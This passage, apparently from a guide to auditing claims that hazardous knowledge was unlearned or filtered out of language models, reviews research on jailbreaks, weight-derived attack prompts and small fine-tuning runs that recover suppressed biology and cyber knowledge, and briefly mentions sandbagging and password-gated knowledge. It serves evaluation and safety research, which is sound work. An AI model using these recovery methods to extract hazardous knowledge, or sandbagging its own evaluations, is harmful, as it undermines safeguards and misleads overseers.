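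Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2027) recovered far less knowledge in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (already circulating in August 2026), which tested five unlearning methods with worked examples and two kinds of jailbreak. ELM was again the exception. It had lowered Zephyr's biology score to 26.6%, but worked examples from ordinary school and college biology raised the score to 55.8%, and a jailbreak spread over several turns of conversation raised it to 54.1%. With every other method, the biology scores stayed between 24% and 34%.

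Many of those low scores are one of the same two values, 24.67% or 24.74%, even across different methods, models and prompts. The most likely explanation is that the models had started to pick the same letter for every question. If so, a score near 25% doesn't show whether the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights. A tester can catch this by counting how often the model picks each letter.

Diamant and colleagues also used an attack that calculates its prompt from the model's weights, which no outsider could do with a closed model. A method called OrthoGrad had reduced Llama 3's biology score from 69.1% to 27.4%. Both ordinary jailbreaks left the score at 24.7%, but the calculated prompts raised it to 62.5%. Someone with only API access would have seen scores near chance, although most of the biology knowledge was still in the model.

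### When the format decides the verdict

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) presents a method that, to protect legitimate science, changes a model's weights only in directions that harmless questions on the same subject barely use. Ronchetti tested it in two formats, which gave opposite results on the open model Qwen3.5-4B.

Ronchetti used open questions to count how often the model complied with 519 hazardous requests. Compliance fell by 91.4%, from 93 requests (17.92%) to 8 (1.54%). Accuracy on the 1,987 multiple-choice questions of WMDP cyber fell from 49.32% to 48.01% (26 fewer correct answers). The model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing shrank by about 5%.

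The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Ronchetti counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as compliance, whether or not it was correct, so the 91.4% describes how often the model answered. The multiple-choice test compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, so the model could not refuse. This fits Ronchetti's conclusion that the method mainly steers the model towards refusing and does not erase the facts. Someone who had already narrowed a problem down to a few options could still use the model to pick the right one.

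Results on another model support this reading. SmolLM3-3B complied with 98.8% of the hazardous requests before the treatment and still refused almost none afterwards. The method seems to strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse, which was very weak in SmolLM3.

Worked examples weakened the effect of unlearning on Qwen. After a single harmless example, the treated model complied with 15.80% of the requests, up from 1.54%. The same example raised the untreated model's rate from 17.92% to 37.38%, so part of the treated model's increase is unrelated to unlearning. A tester who had tried the example only on the treated model would have attributed the whole increase to a failure of the method.

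Multiple-choice questions don't always recover more knowledge than open questions. In the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, multiple choice was the least effective of the eight kinds of jailbreak. It succeeded 45% to 50% of the time with three of the methods, while direct open questions succeeded about 80% of the time. The scoring may partly explain this, since a one-letter reply contains little of the reference answer. A tester needs to have failed to find a fact in both formats before claiming that it is missing.

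### Right answers from a model that never learned the fact

The problems described so far mostly lead testers to miss knowledge that a model still has. Testers can also conclude that knowledge is in the weights when it isn't, and so accuse an honest developer.

Web search is the simplest cause. Many AI products search the web before answering, and a model that finds the brelzine data sheet online will give 84 °C regardless of what its weights contain. The tester should switch search off or use an API without it. To check that search is off, the tester can ask about something published after the model's training ended. If the model answers correctly, it is getting the information from outside.

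Prompts can also reveal the answer. Diamant and colleagues tried a jailbreak system in which one model writes prompts for another, and found that the first model sometimes put the answer into the introduction to the question. They could screen out those cases, but they could not reliably screen out hints, such as a remark about the subject that made one option look more plausible, so they dropped the system from their results. This was less of a risk in the study by Gupta and colleagues, because the model that wrote the prompts had never been trained on the invented authors.

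The hardest possibility to rule out is that the model works out the answer from other information. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who deletes every document containing a certain phone number and retrains the model from scratch. The model may still produce the number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. In another of their examples, a model has never seen any data about a person, but a user supplies the person's age, address and similar details. The model combines these with what it learned about similar people and correctly infers that the person has an illness.

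A model could infer brelzine's melting point from learned information about related dyes, especially if the prompt describes brelzine's chemical structure. If the developer claims only to have filtered out certain documents, a correct answer inferred this way does not disprove that claim.

Arbitrary details help to distinguish memory from inference, because a model can't work out a product's catalogue number or a printing error from chemistry. Suppose the brelzine pages all repeat a mistake, giving the dye's melting point as 84 °C when it is really 91 °C. A model that reasons well from chemistry should answer close to 91 °C. If a model answers 84 °C, it must have learned the figure from those pages or from something that copied them.

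### Asking about safe knowledge next door

Some tests check whether removing hazardous knowledge also damaged knowledge of related subjects. Diamant and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe questions in biology and 100 in cybersecurity, on subjects close to those of the WMDP questions. They compared the results with those on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects that researchers commonly use to check that unlearning did no harm.

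After RMU, Zephyr's overall MMLU score fell only from 58.7% to 57.6%, because averaging across subjects hid larger losses in some areas. Its score fell from 72.0% to 69.2% on school and college biology, and from 98% to 47% on safe questions close to the hazardous ones.

A human expert checked the cybersecurity questions, but only other models checked the biology ones. The questions were meant to be expert level, but the small models answered 96% to 100% of them correctly before unlearning, so many were probably easy. That makes them a poor measure of advanced knowledge, but it doesn't explain a fall of 51 percentage points.

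For a closed model, the tester usually has no version from before the claimed removal to compare with, and must use a previous release or a similar model from another company. A sharp dip in safe knowledge around a hazardous subject suggests that someone intervened there, but doesn't show how. The cause could be unlearning, a training-data filter that also removed harmless documents, refusals, or a filter outside the model.

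Safe questions can also reveal knowledge that a model still has but fails to use. After ELM, Zephyr answered only 28% of the neighbouring biology questions correctly, but it answered 93% correctly when the prompt included worked examples from the same set. Most of the safe knowledge that seemed to be gone was still in the model. A tester who sees this in a closed model has good reason to suspect that the hazardous knowledge next to it is hidden in the same way. The test doesn't require asking for any hazardous facts.

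### Traces of unlearning in ordinary answers

Unlearning can also be detectable in a model's replies on unrelated subjects. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to tell the outputs of original models from those of unlearned ones. It was right more than 90% of the time even when the prompts were unrelated to the unlearned subject. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

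An outsider would find this hard to repeat on a closed model. The classifier learns from examples from before and after unlearning, and developers rarely offer the earlier version of a model. According to Chen and colleagues, the traces of unlearning are clearest in the activations just before the model chooses a token, and an API does not return those activations. A classifier trained on open models might still work on a closed one, but a different writing style or an unfamiliar unlearning method could cause errors.

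Traces of unlearning may even reveal what the developer tried to remove. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that a particular text had been in the forget set. They identified such texts with up to 99% accuracy across 258 models and four unlearning methods. This is a privacy problem, because trying to hide a text draws attention to it. But it would be useful for testing removal claims, since developers seldom publish their forget sets.

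A trace of unlearning in a model's answers shows that someone changed the model, but not whether the change removed any knowledge. It would be evidence against a developer's claim that the model was never trained on the material, because such a model would have nothing to unlearn, but not against a claim that unlearning took place.

If the old and new versions of a model are both online, comparing them can reveal more, but the results need careful interpretation. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts deleted data by comparing a model's token scores before and after the deletion. The attack works even if the developer retrained the new model from scratch without the data, because the information comes from the old model, which still holds it. The attack is therefore a good reason to take the old version offline, but it isn't evidence that the new version retains the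 data.

### What 300 failures are worth

Suppose that none of this turns anything up. The tester has written a large collection of prompts about brelzine, draws 300 of them at random, runs each one once, and never gets 84 °C. Let *p* be the probability that a prompt from this collection brings out the fact. If the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The largest *p* that would still leave a 5% chance of this happening is the solution of

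(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of failures, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures.

If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once, and one who asks 1,000 times is almost certain to. The user also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is harder with a melting point than with computer code they can test by running it.

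The limit assumes that the observations are independent, and testers can easily violate that assumption. If the API is set to return the most probable answer every time, sending one prompt 300 times gives only one observation. If the tester writes 30 prompts and runs each ten times, the repeats reveal little about how the model would answer other prompts. Counting each of the 30 prompts once gives a limit of 9.5%.

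A single correct answer needs to be interpreted as carefully as a run of wrong ones. If a model knows nothing about brelzine and guesses a whole number from 30 to 200 °C, with each equally likely, it will give the correct answer, 84, about once in 171 tries and has an 83% chance of giving it at least once in 300. One correct answer in 300 is therefore consistent with guessing. Thirty would suggest that the model knows something about brelzine, provided that it doesn't answer 84 just as often for the dyes with made-up names.

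Above all, the 1% applies only to the collection of prompts the tester sampled from. Diamant and colleagues' OrthoGrad model stayed at chance under two kinds of jailbreak but reached 62.5% under another kind of prompt. More runs of the failed jailbreaks would have narrowed the margin of error but still led to the wrong conclusion.

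## How does a fine-tuning test tell hidden knowledge from new learning?

Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that no prompt elicits, but it can also add new knowledge. If a tester trains a closed model on the brelzine data sheet and the model then answers 84 °C, the result doesn't show whether the developer had removed the knowledge, because a model that had never read about brelzine would give the same answer after the same training.

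Deeb and Roger point out that the number of training steps a model takes to relearn a fact means little without a baseline. A model that relearns the melting point after a handful of steps presumably still held some trace of it, but nobody knows how many steps it would have needed to learn the fact for the first time. A tester can get a baseline by giving the same training to a model that never saw the material, if one exists. Deeb and Roger instead propose testing the model only on facts that the training data leaves out.

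### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. (The answer is 1948.) Now imagine a world where the answer was 1949, and where a developer trained a model on that date and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights in the two worlds should not differ in any predictable way. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights before unlearning and U for the unlearning method, the condition is

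I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I stands for *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells you nothing about the other.

No one can check this directly, so they approximate it:

1. Gather facts that the model should have lost. They must be independent, so that someone who knew all but one of them still couldn't guess the last.
2. Split them at random into training facts and held-out facts.
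3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the training facts.
4. Test it on the held-out facts.

Suppose a developer says it removed a model's knowledge of a whole catalogue of 785 invented dyes. The tester trains the model on the catalogue numbers of 628 dyes, then asks for the numbers of the other 157. If the model has lost all the numbers, it learns the 628 and can only guess at the rest. If unlearning merely stopped the model from giving catalogue numbers, training it to give 628 of them should undo that, and it should give the other 157 correctly too. Melting points would be a poorer choice for this test, because the model could infer some of the 157 from similar dyes among the 628.

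Roger's essay *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* adds that the method should be fairly robust to *sandbagging*, where a model does worse than it could, because fine-tuning trains the model to answer exactly the kind of questions in the test.

Deeb and Roger tried the method on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They used four sets of facts, each with 628 for training and 157 held out.

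| Facts | What keeps the held-out answers from leaking |
|---|---|
| Years of 20th-century events | One event's date says little about another's |
| MMLU, the broad test of school and university subjects | The training and held-out questions come from different subjects |
| WMDP biology and cyber | Deeb and Roger deleted near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, which left 785 of 3,260 |
| Birth years of invented people | The years are random |

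They unlearned each set in three ways: with RMU, with gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on other text, and by training on wrong answers. The unlearning used plain sentences, while the fine-tuning and the tests used multiple-choice questions.

On the three sets of facts that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining, every unlearned model recovered to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on held-out facts. Stronger unlearning did little to prevent this. The model still recovered held-out historical dates even when RMU was strong enough to lower its accuracy to 25% on material it was supposed to keep.

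The results differed for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had to teach to Llama 3 by fine-tuning before unlearning them. RMU again left most of them recoverable, but the recovery rate was under 35% with the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by late fine-tuning are stored more superficially and are easier to remove. If so, experiments on invented facts, including those on the fictional authors in TOFU, may make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

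This exception appeared only after Deeb and Roger corrected the birthday dataset. In an early version, some names occurred more than once with different dates, and the test recovered the information. After an anonymous reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the recovery mostly disappeared for two of the three methods. The claim in Roger's essay that no technique came close to halving held-out accuracy on any dataset is therefore no longer true for the birthdays.

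Deeb and Roger also checked that the test can find knowledge they knew was still in the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. They trained the birthdays into the first half of the stack until accuracy reached 98%, then unlearned them by changing only the second half, which left the layers that had learned the facts unchanged. Accuracy fell to 35%, but after fine-tuning on some of the birthdays, it rose to 83% on the others.

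### Correcting for guesses

Deeb and Roger calculate the 88% by dividing the unlearned model's held-out accuracy after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Training both models is a good control, because any benefit from practising the format raises both scores. But they don't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing. If the original model scores 65% on questions with four options, a model that has lost all the relevant knowledge and guesses will score about 25%, which gives a "recovery rate" of 25/65, or 38%.

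Suppose a model scores 65% before unlearning and 27% after it, and then 60% on held-out facts once the tester has fine-tuned it. The share of above-chance accuracy that the model now has is

(60 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 35/40 = 87.5%

So 35 of the original 40 points above chance are back, including two that never went away. The raw ratio, 60/65, would be 92%.

Subtracting chance makes sense because a model that can recall a share *k* of the answers and picks the rest at random has an accuracy of *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Solving for *k* gives (accuracy − 25%)/75%. By this estimate, the example model could recall 53% of the answers at first, 3% after unlearning and 47% after fine-tuning.

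The same correction for chance lowers the headline result without changing its meaning. If the original model scored 65%, a raw ratio of 88% means a score of 57.2%, or about 80% of the points above chance. The correction matters more for the birthdays, because a model that guesses has a raw ratio of about 25% when the original knows nearly every answer. A recovery rate below 35% could therefore mean that fine-tuning recovered almost none of the knowledge.

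Small samples make these figures imprecise. With 157 held-out questions, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the recovered share in the example could be anywhere from 68% to 100%. Deeb and Roger average over two splits, which reduces the margin to at most 5.5 points.

They also tried six learning rates (how far each step moves the weights), checked the model after each of six passes through the training data, and reported the best result, which gave up to 36 chances for a high score by luck. As a control for this, they fine-tuned a Llama 3 that had never seen the invented birthdays. Its best held-out score was 31.2% (49 of 157). A model that guesses has roughly a 5% chance of doing that well in a single try, so that score is unremarkable as the best of many. A tester who searches settings this way shouldn't call 31% a recovery. As with prompt wordings, it is cleaner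 to choose the settings on one set of questions and report the score on another.

### Ten examples about something else

A tester can also rule out new learning by fine-tuning on data that has little to do with the lost facts. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three altered versions of the open model Zephyr on ten examples of material that unlearning was meant to leave alone, such as general biology. Developers had treated one version with RMU. Łucki and colleagues made the other two, one with NPO, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, and one with DPO, used here as a form of refusal training. Zephyr originally scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

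| Treatment | Score after treatment | Score after ten examples | Share of above-chance accuracy present (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 93% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 70% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 81% |

After fine-tuning on ten examples about other topics, the RMU model gained 31.7 points on 1,273 questions, or about 400 more correct answers. The ten examples can't have taught it those answers. MMLU scores moved by less than two points, so the model didn't simply get better at everything. With 1,000 examples, all three versions returned to the original level. Ten examples undid RMU more completely than they undid refusal training, which nobody claims removes knowledge.

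Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, used text closer to the subject. They picked 15 WMDP questions, had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general background from public articles, and had it delete any passage that gave an answer. They asked an unlearned model 70 questions without the answer options, and GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The average grade was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent and 6.2 after fine-tuning on the background text, which was close to the grade before unlearning.

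Some of that rise came only from the model's return to readable English, since gradient ascent had left it writing gibberish. The grading could also be lenient. On a question about smart-home security, the fine-tuned model produced a generic essay that began by explaining what smart homes are, and it got a 6, one point less than the original model's answer.

The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret because they include fine-tuning on gibberish as a comparison. The model scored 24.67% without fine-tuning, 25.05% after fine-tuning on gibberish, 43.76% after fine-tuning on the background text in German, and 47.79% after fine-tuning on the same kind of text in English. In this test, fine-tuning substantially raised the score only when the text was meaningful and related to the subject.

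### The shape of the sentence

The training text may only have needed to resemble the test questions in form. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and then tested whether it could give their full names. They compared two sets of training questions, one asking for other facts about the same authors, such as where they were born, and one asking for the full names of different authors.

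After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, even though the training text contained them. Fine-tuning on full-name questions about other people recovered the names within a few updates. This is good evidence that the fine-tuning did not teach the model the names, because the training set that worked did not contain them.

Yoon and colleagues explain the result by looking at which words unlearning had made unlikely. The answers in the forget set all begin in nearly the same way ("The full name of the fictitious author…"). Unlearning had mostly suppressed this opening and had affected the names much less. Training on the same sentence pattern restored the opening, and the model then produced the names again. When the researchers instead unlearned the facts in many different phrasings, this training no longer restored the names.

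Yoon and colleagues also re-examined BLUR, an earlier benchmark in which recovery depended on how closely the training text matched the lost subject. BLUR's training sets differed in size, so some models had trained for more steps than others. Yoon and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps and used its best score from any point in training. In a test on Harry Potter, "lorem ipsum"-style filler text then restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter did.

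This seems to conflict with the gibberish result of Hu and colleagues, but the two experiments used different measures. Yoon and colleagues measured how many words a reply shared with the original model's reply, and that score can rise when a model recovers common phrases. Using the highest score reached at any point also favours chance peaks. The multiple-choice result seems the better guide to whether filler text brings back facts, but it comes from only one unlearning method.

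The training questions should match the test questions in both subject and format. The held-out design ensures this because both sets come from the same collection. The tester should also check the model at several points during training. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a model had unlearned that an invented novelist wrote a book called "Le Petit Sultan". It gave a wrong title after 15 steps of fine-tuning, the right one after 30, and a wrong one again after 48.

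### When the training text is also the test

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between the accuracy recovered by prompting and by fine-tuning. The researchers put the open model Yi-6B through 100 rounds of gradient ascent on scientific abstracts and computer code, and its accuracy on that text fell from 78.9% to zero. Reworded prompts and a jailbreak each raised it to 0.03%, and five worked examples raised it to 0.01%, while fine-tuning raised it to 78.2%.

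But their standard fine-tuning data is the forget set itself, so the model was trained on the same text used to test it. The 78.2% alone therefore can't show whether fine-tuning recovered hidden knowledge or taught it to the model. A further experiment helps because it varies both the source and the amount of training text.

| Training text, relative to the size of the forget set | The forget set | Text the model was meant to keep | Unrelated text |
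|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

Unrelated text can't have taught the model those abstracts, and it still brought accuracy back to 65.7%. So teaching explains little of the recovery.

Fine-tuning may not have restored specific memories, however. The 100 rounds had severely damaged the model. At a slightly gentler setting, Xu and colleagues found that accuracy on text the model was meant to keep fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39.6% to zero. Any model that relearns English and programming will do fairly well on abstracts and code, including ones it has never seen. Xu and colleagues considered it too expensive to retrain a reference model, so there is no figure for how well one would do. Their experiment is strong evidence that fine-tuning can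 restore a model's abilities when prompts can't, but weaker evidence about how many of the deleted texts the model still held.

### A damaged model that gets better

General ability can inflate a score on hazardous questions in the same way. A 2026 replication shows this with six unlearned versions of Llama 3. The training data was school mathematics, which contains no biology. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

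After fine-tuning, the version treated with RMU rose from 28.1% to 69.5% on WMDP biology while its MMLU score slipped from 62.5% to 59.2%, so only the supposedly lost subject improved. A version treated with a form of gradient ascent rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP biology, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. That version had scored near chance on both tests before fine-tuning, so its biology gain was part of a general recovery.

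Mathematics lessons can't have taught the second model any biology either, so some of its 54.1% probably reflects surviving knowledge. But a model that can read the questions again may also pick up on cues such as the length of the options, which is enough to score 46% on this test. The same doubt applies to the 47.79% that Hu and colleagues obtained with English background text, but less strongly to the 61.6% that Łucki and colleagues got from ten examples.

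The simplest control is to test general ability before and after fine-tuning. A tester can also drop the questions that other models answer from the options alone, as O'Brien and colleagues did. The best control is to use arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out through general skill. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026), for example, studies how models learn the identifier codes for terms in a structured vocabulary.

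A tester may also want to separate the effect of practicing the format from the effect of learning new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes a way to do this by sorting facts according to whether the model already knows them well. Training on well-known facts can improve the model's grasp of the task but adds no knowledge. To test a removal claim, the tester would fine-tune the model on harmless facts it already gives correctly, in the format of the test, and then ask about the hazardous ones. If the model can now give those hazardous facts, the training can't have supplied them.

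### The right letter for the wrong reason

A model can also recover its multiple-choice score without recovering the ability to use what it knows. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had been unlearned with RMU, its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 31% to 48%, close to the original model's 52%. Its grade on questions without answer options rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 for the original. Most of its written replies repeated a single token.

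In that case the knowledge was in the model and something was blocking the output. Hu and colleagues knew which layer RMU had corrupted, so they set its weights to zero and fine-tuned again. The grade for written answers rose to 4.84.

In the replication on Llama 3, when RMU-type models switched to the correct option, only 40% to 47% of their written explanations supported it. The others contradicted the option, made no sense or were unrelated to it. These figures come from editing the models' activations. A smaller check after fine-tuning found a similar pattern, though the grader knew which answers were which.

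Only 40% to 47% of the explanations for recovered answers held up, compared with 60% to 63% for questions the same models had answered correctly all along. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the damage done by unlearning, but explanations for recovered answers still scored 13 to 23 points lower.

Incoherent explanations matter a great deal when the question is whether the model could help an attacker. They matter less when testing a developer's claim that the information is gone. If a model picks the right one of four arbitrary catalogue numbers far more often than chance, the numbers are in its weights, however badly it explains the choice. The tester can guard against shortcuts by shuffling the options, asking for some answers in free text, and having someone grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

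### Where the held-out design struggles

A reader of Roger's essay raised the opposite worry, that the test might be too harsh. Even if everything about Harry Potter were perfectly removed from a model, the remaining knowledge might constrain what was missing so tightly that a little training on related text would restore it. Roger replied that such a removal would be little comfort, because a misuser could restore the knowledge too. Under Deeb and Roger's definition, the objection fails for arbitrary facts. If what remains in the model is enough to infer that the year was 1948, the weights still carry information about the year.

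Skills are harder to test than facts. Practice at one programming task helps with the next, so the ability to write code is hard to split into independent halves. This limits the test's use for a claim like Anthropic's about Opus 4.7, which concerned cyber skill rather than a list of facts.

The test can also miss knowledge that the model still has. Deeb and Roger expect this if a method hides each fact in a different part of the model, because uncovering some facts would then leave the rest hidden. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* describes a more worrying possibility, in which a model resists fine-tuning and gives the hazardous facts only when the prompt contains a password. Such resistance has been weak so far. RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, failed once Deeb and Roger tried enough learning rates.

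Rare facts may be especially hard to bring back. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which "Mark" repeatedly followed "Anthony", made it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on text that stopped at "Anthony". When the pair had occurred seven times in each list, the model produced it in 8% of tests after seven fine-tuning steps and in every test after 17 steps. When the pair had occurred only once, the model never produced it.

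Fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge the tester is looking for. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations* describes the false statements that follow training on unfamiliar facts as a kind of forgetting, in which the new facts interfere with older ones. A tester can check for this by leaving some harmless facts that the model knows well out of the training data and seeing whether it still gives them correctly afterward.

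### Which steps need only a hosted service

All the models in these experiments are open, and the researchers used that access in different ways. Hu and colleagues suggest that an outsider could run their kind of fine-tuning through an API, and the central steps of the held-out test require only training examples and answers.

| Step | Is hosted fine-tuning enough? |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune on some facts and ask about others | Yes, if the host accepts the examples |
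| Repeat with harmless facts or gibberish as a control | Yes, on the same condition |
| Test general ability before and after | Yes |
| Score the option with the highest probability | Only if the API returns token probabilities; otherwise the tester must count the letters the model writes |
| Search through learning rates and check the model during training | Only as far as the host's settings allow |
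| Give the original model the same training | Only if the developer still offers the version from before unlearning |
| Zero a damaged layer, or train only half the layers | No, this needs the weights |
| Look for suppressed knowledge in the activations | No, this needs access to the activations |

Losing the last two steps is a smaller setback for a tester than one might expect. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), which looks for traces of suppressed knowledge in activations, notes that no single existing measure reliably predicts whether someone could recover that knowledge.

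Not having the original model is a bigger problem, because outsiders can't calculate the recovered share without it. If a closed model scores 60% on held-out facts after fine-tuning, an outsider can't tell whether the developer removed a tenth of the knowledge or half. But the outsider can still refute a claim that the model knows none of the facts. Guessing on 157 independent questions with four options yields about 39 correct answers, so a model that gets 94 right (60%) isn't guessing.

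## How does a model that never saw the material respond to the same training?

If a closed model outputs 84 °C after 20 steps of fine-tuning on the brelzine data sheet, a tester needs a baseline to judge whether that is fast. Testing on held-out facts removes the need for a baseline, but only if the tester has enough independent facts. Otherwise the tester needs to compare the model's *relearning curve*, which plots its score against the amount of fine-tuning, with that of a reference model that gets the same training. Researchers who train their own models can produce both curves. They have found that a model that never saw the material can score well above chance, and that training on other material can raise its score further.

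### What the two curves should look like

If a model still has the knowledge, fine-tuning only needs to undo whatever suppresses it. The score should jump within a few steps, even if the training text doesn't contain the facts, and then level off near where it was before unlearning. If the knowledge is absent, the model has to learn it from the training text. The score should rise gradually, and only on facts that the text contains or implies.

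Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared the two cases, using medicine as a harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. They trained some models on text without the medical material and treated others with RMU, the unlearning method that disturbs activations. They then fine-tuned all the models on medical papers until each predicted medical text as well as an ordinary model did. The RMU models started with much worse predictions than the filtered models but improved sharply almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually.

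The amount of training each model needed to catch up was a less reliable sign than the shape of the curve. At 1.8 billion weights, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as a model for which Rathi and Radford had replaced individual medical words and phrases in the training text with a placeholder, but two-thirds as many as a model trained without whole medical documents. Deleting documents probably leaves many medical passages in documents mostly about other subjects. The model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power, compared with less than a seven-thousandth for the model trained with placeholders. Two developers could therefore both truthfully say they had filtered out medicine, even if their models relearn it at very different speeds.

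Slow relearning does not prove removal either. *UNO* (2025) describes a relearning test on image generators that had unlearned one class of picture, using a model retrained without that class as the reference. On a set of celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more of the lost class than the reference did, which suggests that information had survived. But on handwritten digits, every unlearned model recovered less than the reference. Unlearning had changed those models in some way that obstructs learning, rather than returning them to the state of a model that never saw the digit.

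Even before the shared training begins, an unlearned model can differ from one that never saw the material. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output probabilities and those of a retrained reference, where zero means identical. On TOFU's invented authors, gradient ascent and NPO produced models 0.7 to 1.2 from the reference. At the same level of forgetting, methods that steer the model back towards an earlier state produced models about 0.1 away.

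The quantity to watch is therefore the difference between the curves at each point:

excess(*t*) = tested model's score after *t* steps − reference model's score after *t* steps

For a suppressed model, the excess may be negative at first and then turn sharply positive. It shrinks again with more training on the facts, because the reference model learns them too. A tester who checks only at the end of training could find equal scores and miss the evidence.

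### A 6.9-billion-weight model that never read the flagged biology

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough study of models trained without hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered and unfiltered models on 550 billion tokens each. Their filter flagged any document containing at least two of 6,178 terms, which a language model had extracted from papers labelled by experts. The strict version removed every flagged document. The gentler version did the same except in the last 50 billion tokens, which were richer in science, where a classifier restored some of the flagged documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

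The word list caught 98% of the hazardous-topic documents in a test set. If misses are independent, a fact that appears in 50 such documents still has a 64% chance of remaining in at least one document that the list misses (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The filtered models are therefore close to a true reference model but probably not identical to one.

They did much better on WMDP biology than a model that guesses:

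| WMDP biology questions | Unfiltered | Gentler filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| The 405 that other models can answer from the options alone | 73.3% | 56.8% | 49.1% |
| The other 868 | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| 1,076 questions with each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |

On the full test, the strictly filtered model kept a little over half of the unfiltered model's above-chance accuracy. Its score fell to chance only when it could not compare the options. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from documents the filter missed, and some from general biology or cues in the options. Either way, a tester who expects 25% from a model without the knowledge would wrongly accuse a developer whose filter worked as well as this one.

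O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the filtered model did worse only because it had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions, after removing any that their word list flagged. On the 868 harder questions, the unfiltered model gained 2.1 points and the filtered one 2.0. The gap stayed at just under 10 points, as it should if the filtered model lacks the knowledge. In Łucki and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, ten harmless examples raised an RMU model's score by 31.7 points.

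O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with models that had undergone circuit breaking, the method applied after training that earlier work had found hardest to undo. They tested circuit breaking with and without an extra stage that trains the model to withstand attacks on its activations. Before any fine-tuning, the circuit-broken models did worse than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions, so a tester who could only ask questions might have thought they knew less. After fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, the circuit-broken models quickly recovered and overtook the filtered models, whose scores didn't change.

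The researchers then fine-tuned the models on papers about the hazardous subjects for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as the circuit-broken ones. How fast a model learns also depends on the text. In a separate run, O'Brien and colleagues trained on 80,000 of the documents their classifier had rated most hazardous, and this raised WMDP scores less than the same number of tokens from the papers did. A tester therefore can't compare a closed model's curve with a published one unless both models trained on the same text.

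The filtered models could still answer questions from a passage in the prompt unless O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking. They tested this with 1,000 questions that another model had written from abstracts of scientific papers. No combination of defences held when they both fine-tuned the model and put the abstract in the prompt.

### A reduction of a third, or 2.9 points

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) also compares pairs of models trained from scratch. One model in each pair trained on unfiltered text, and the other on text from which a classifier had removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of examples.

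They report that filtering cut performance on WMDP questions by 33% "relative". The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. With chance at 25%, the calculation is

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

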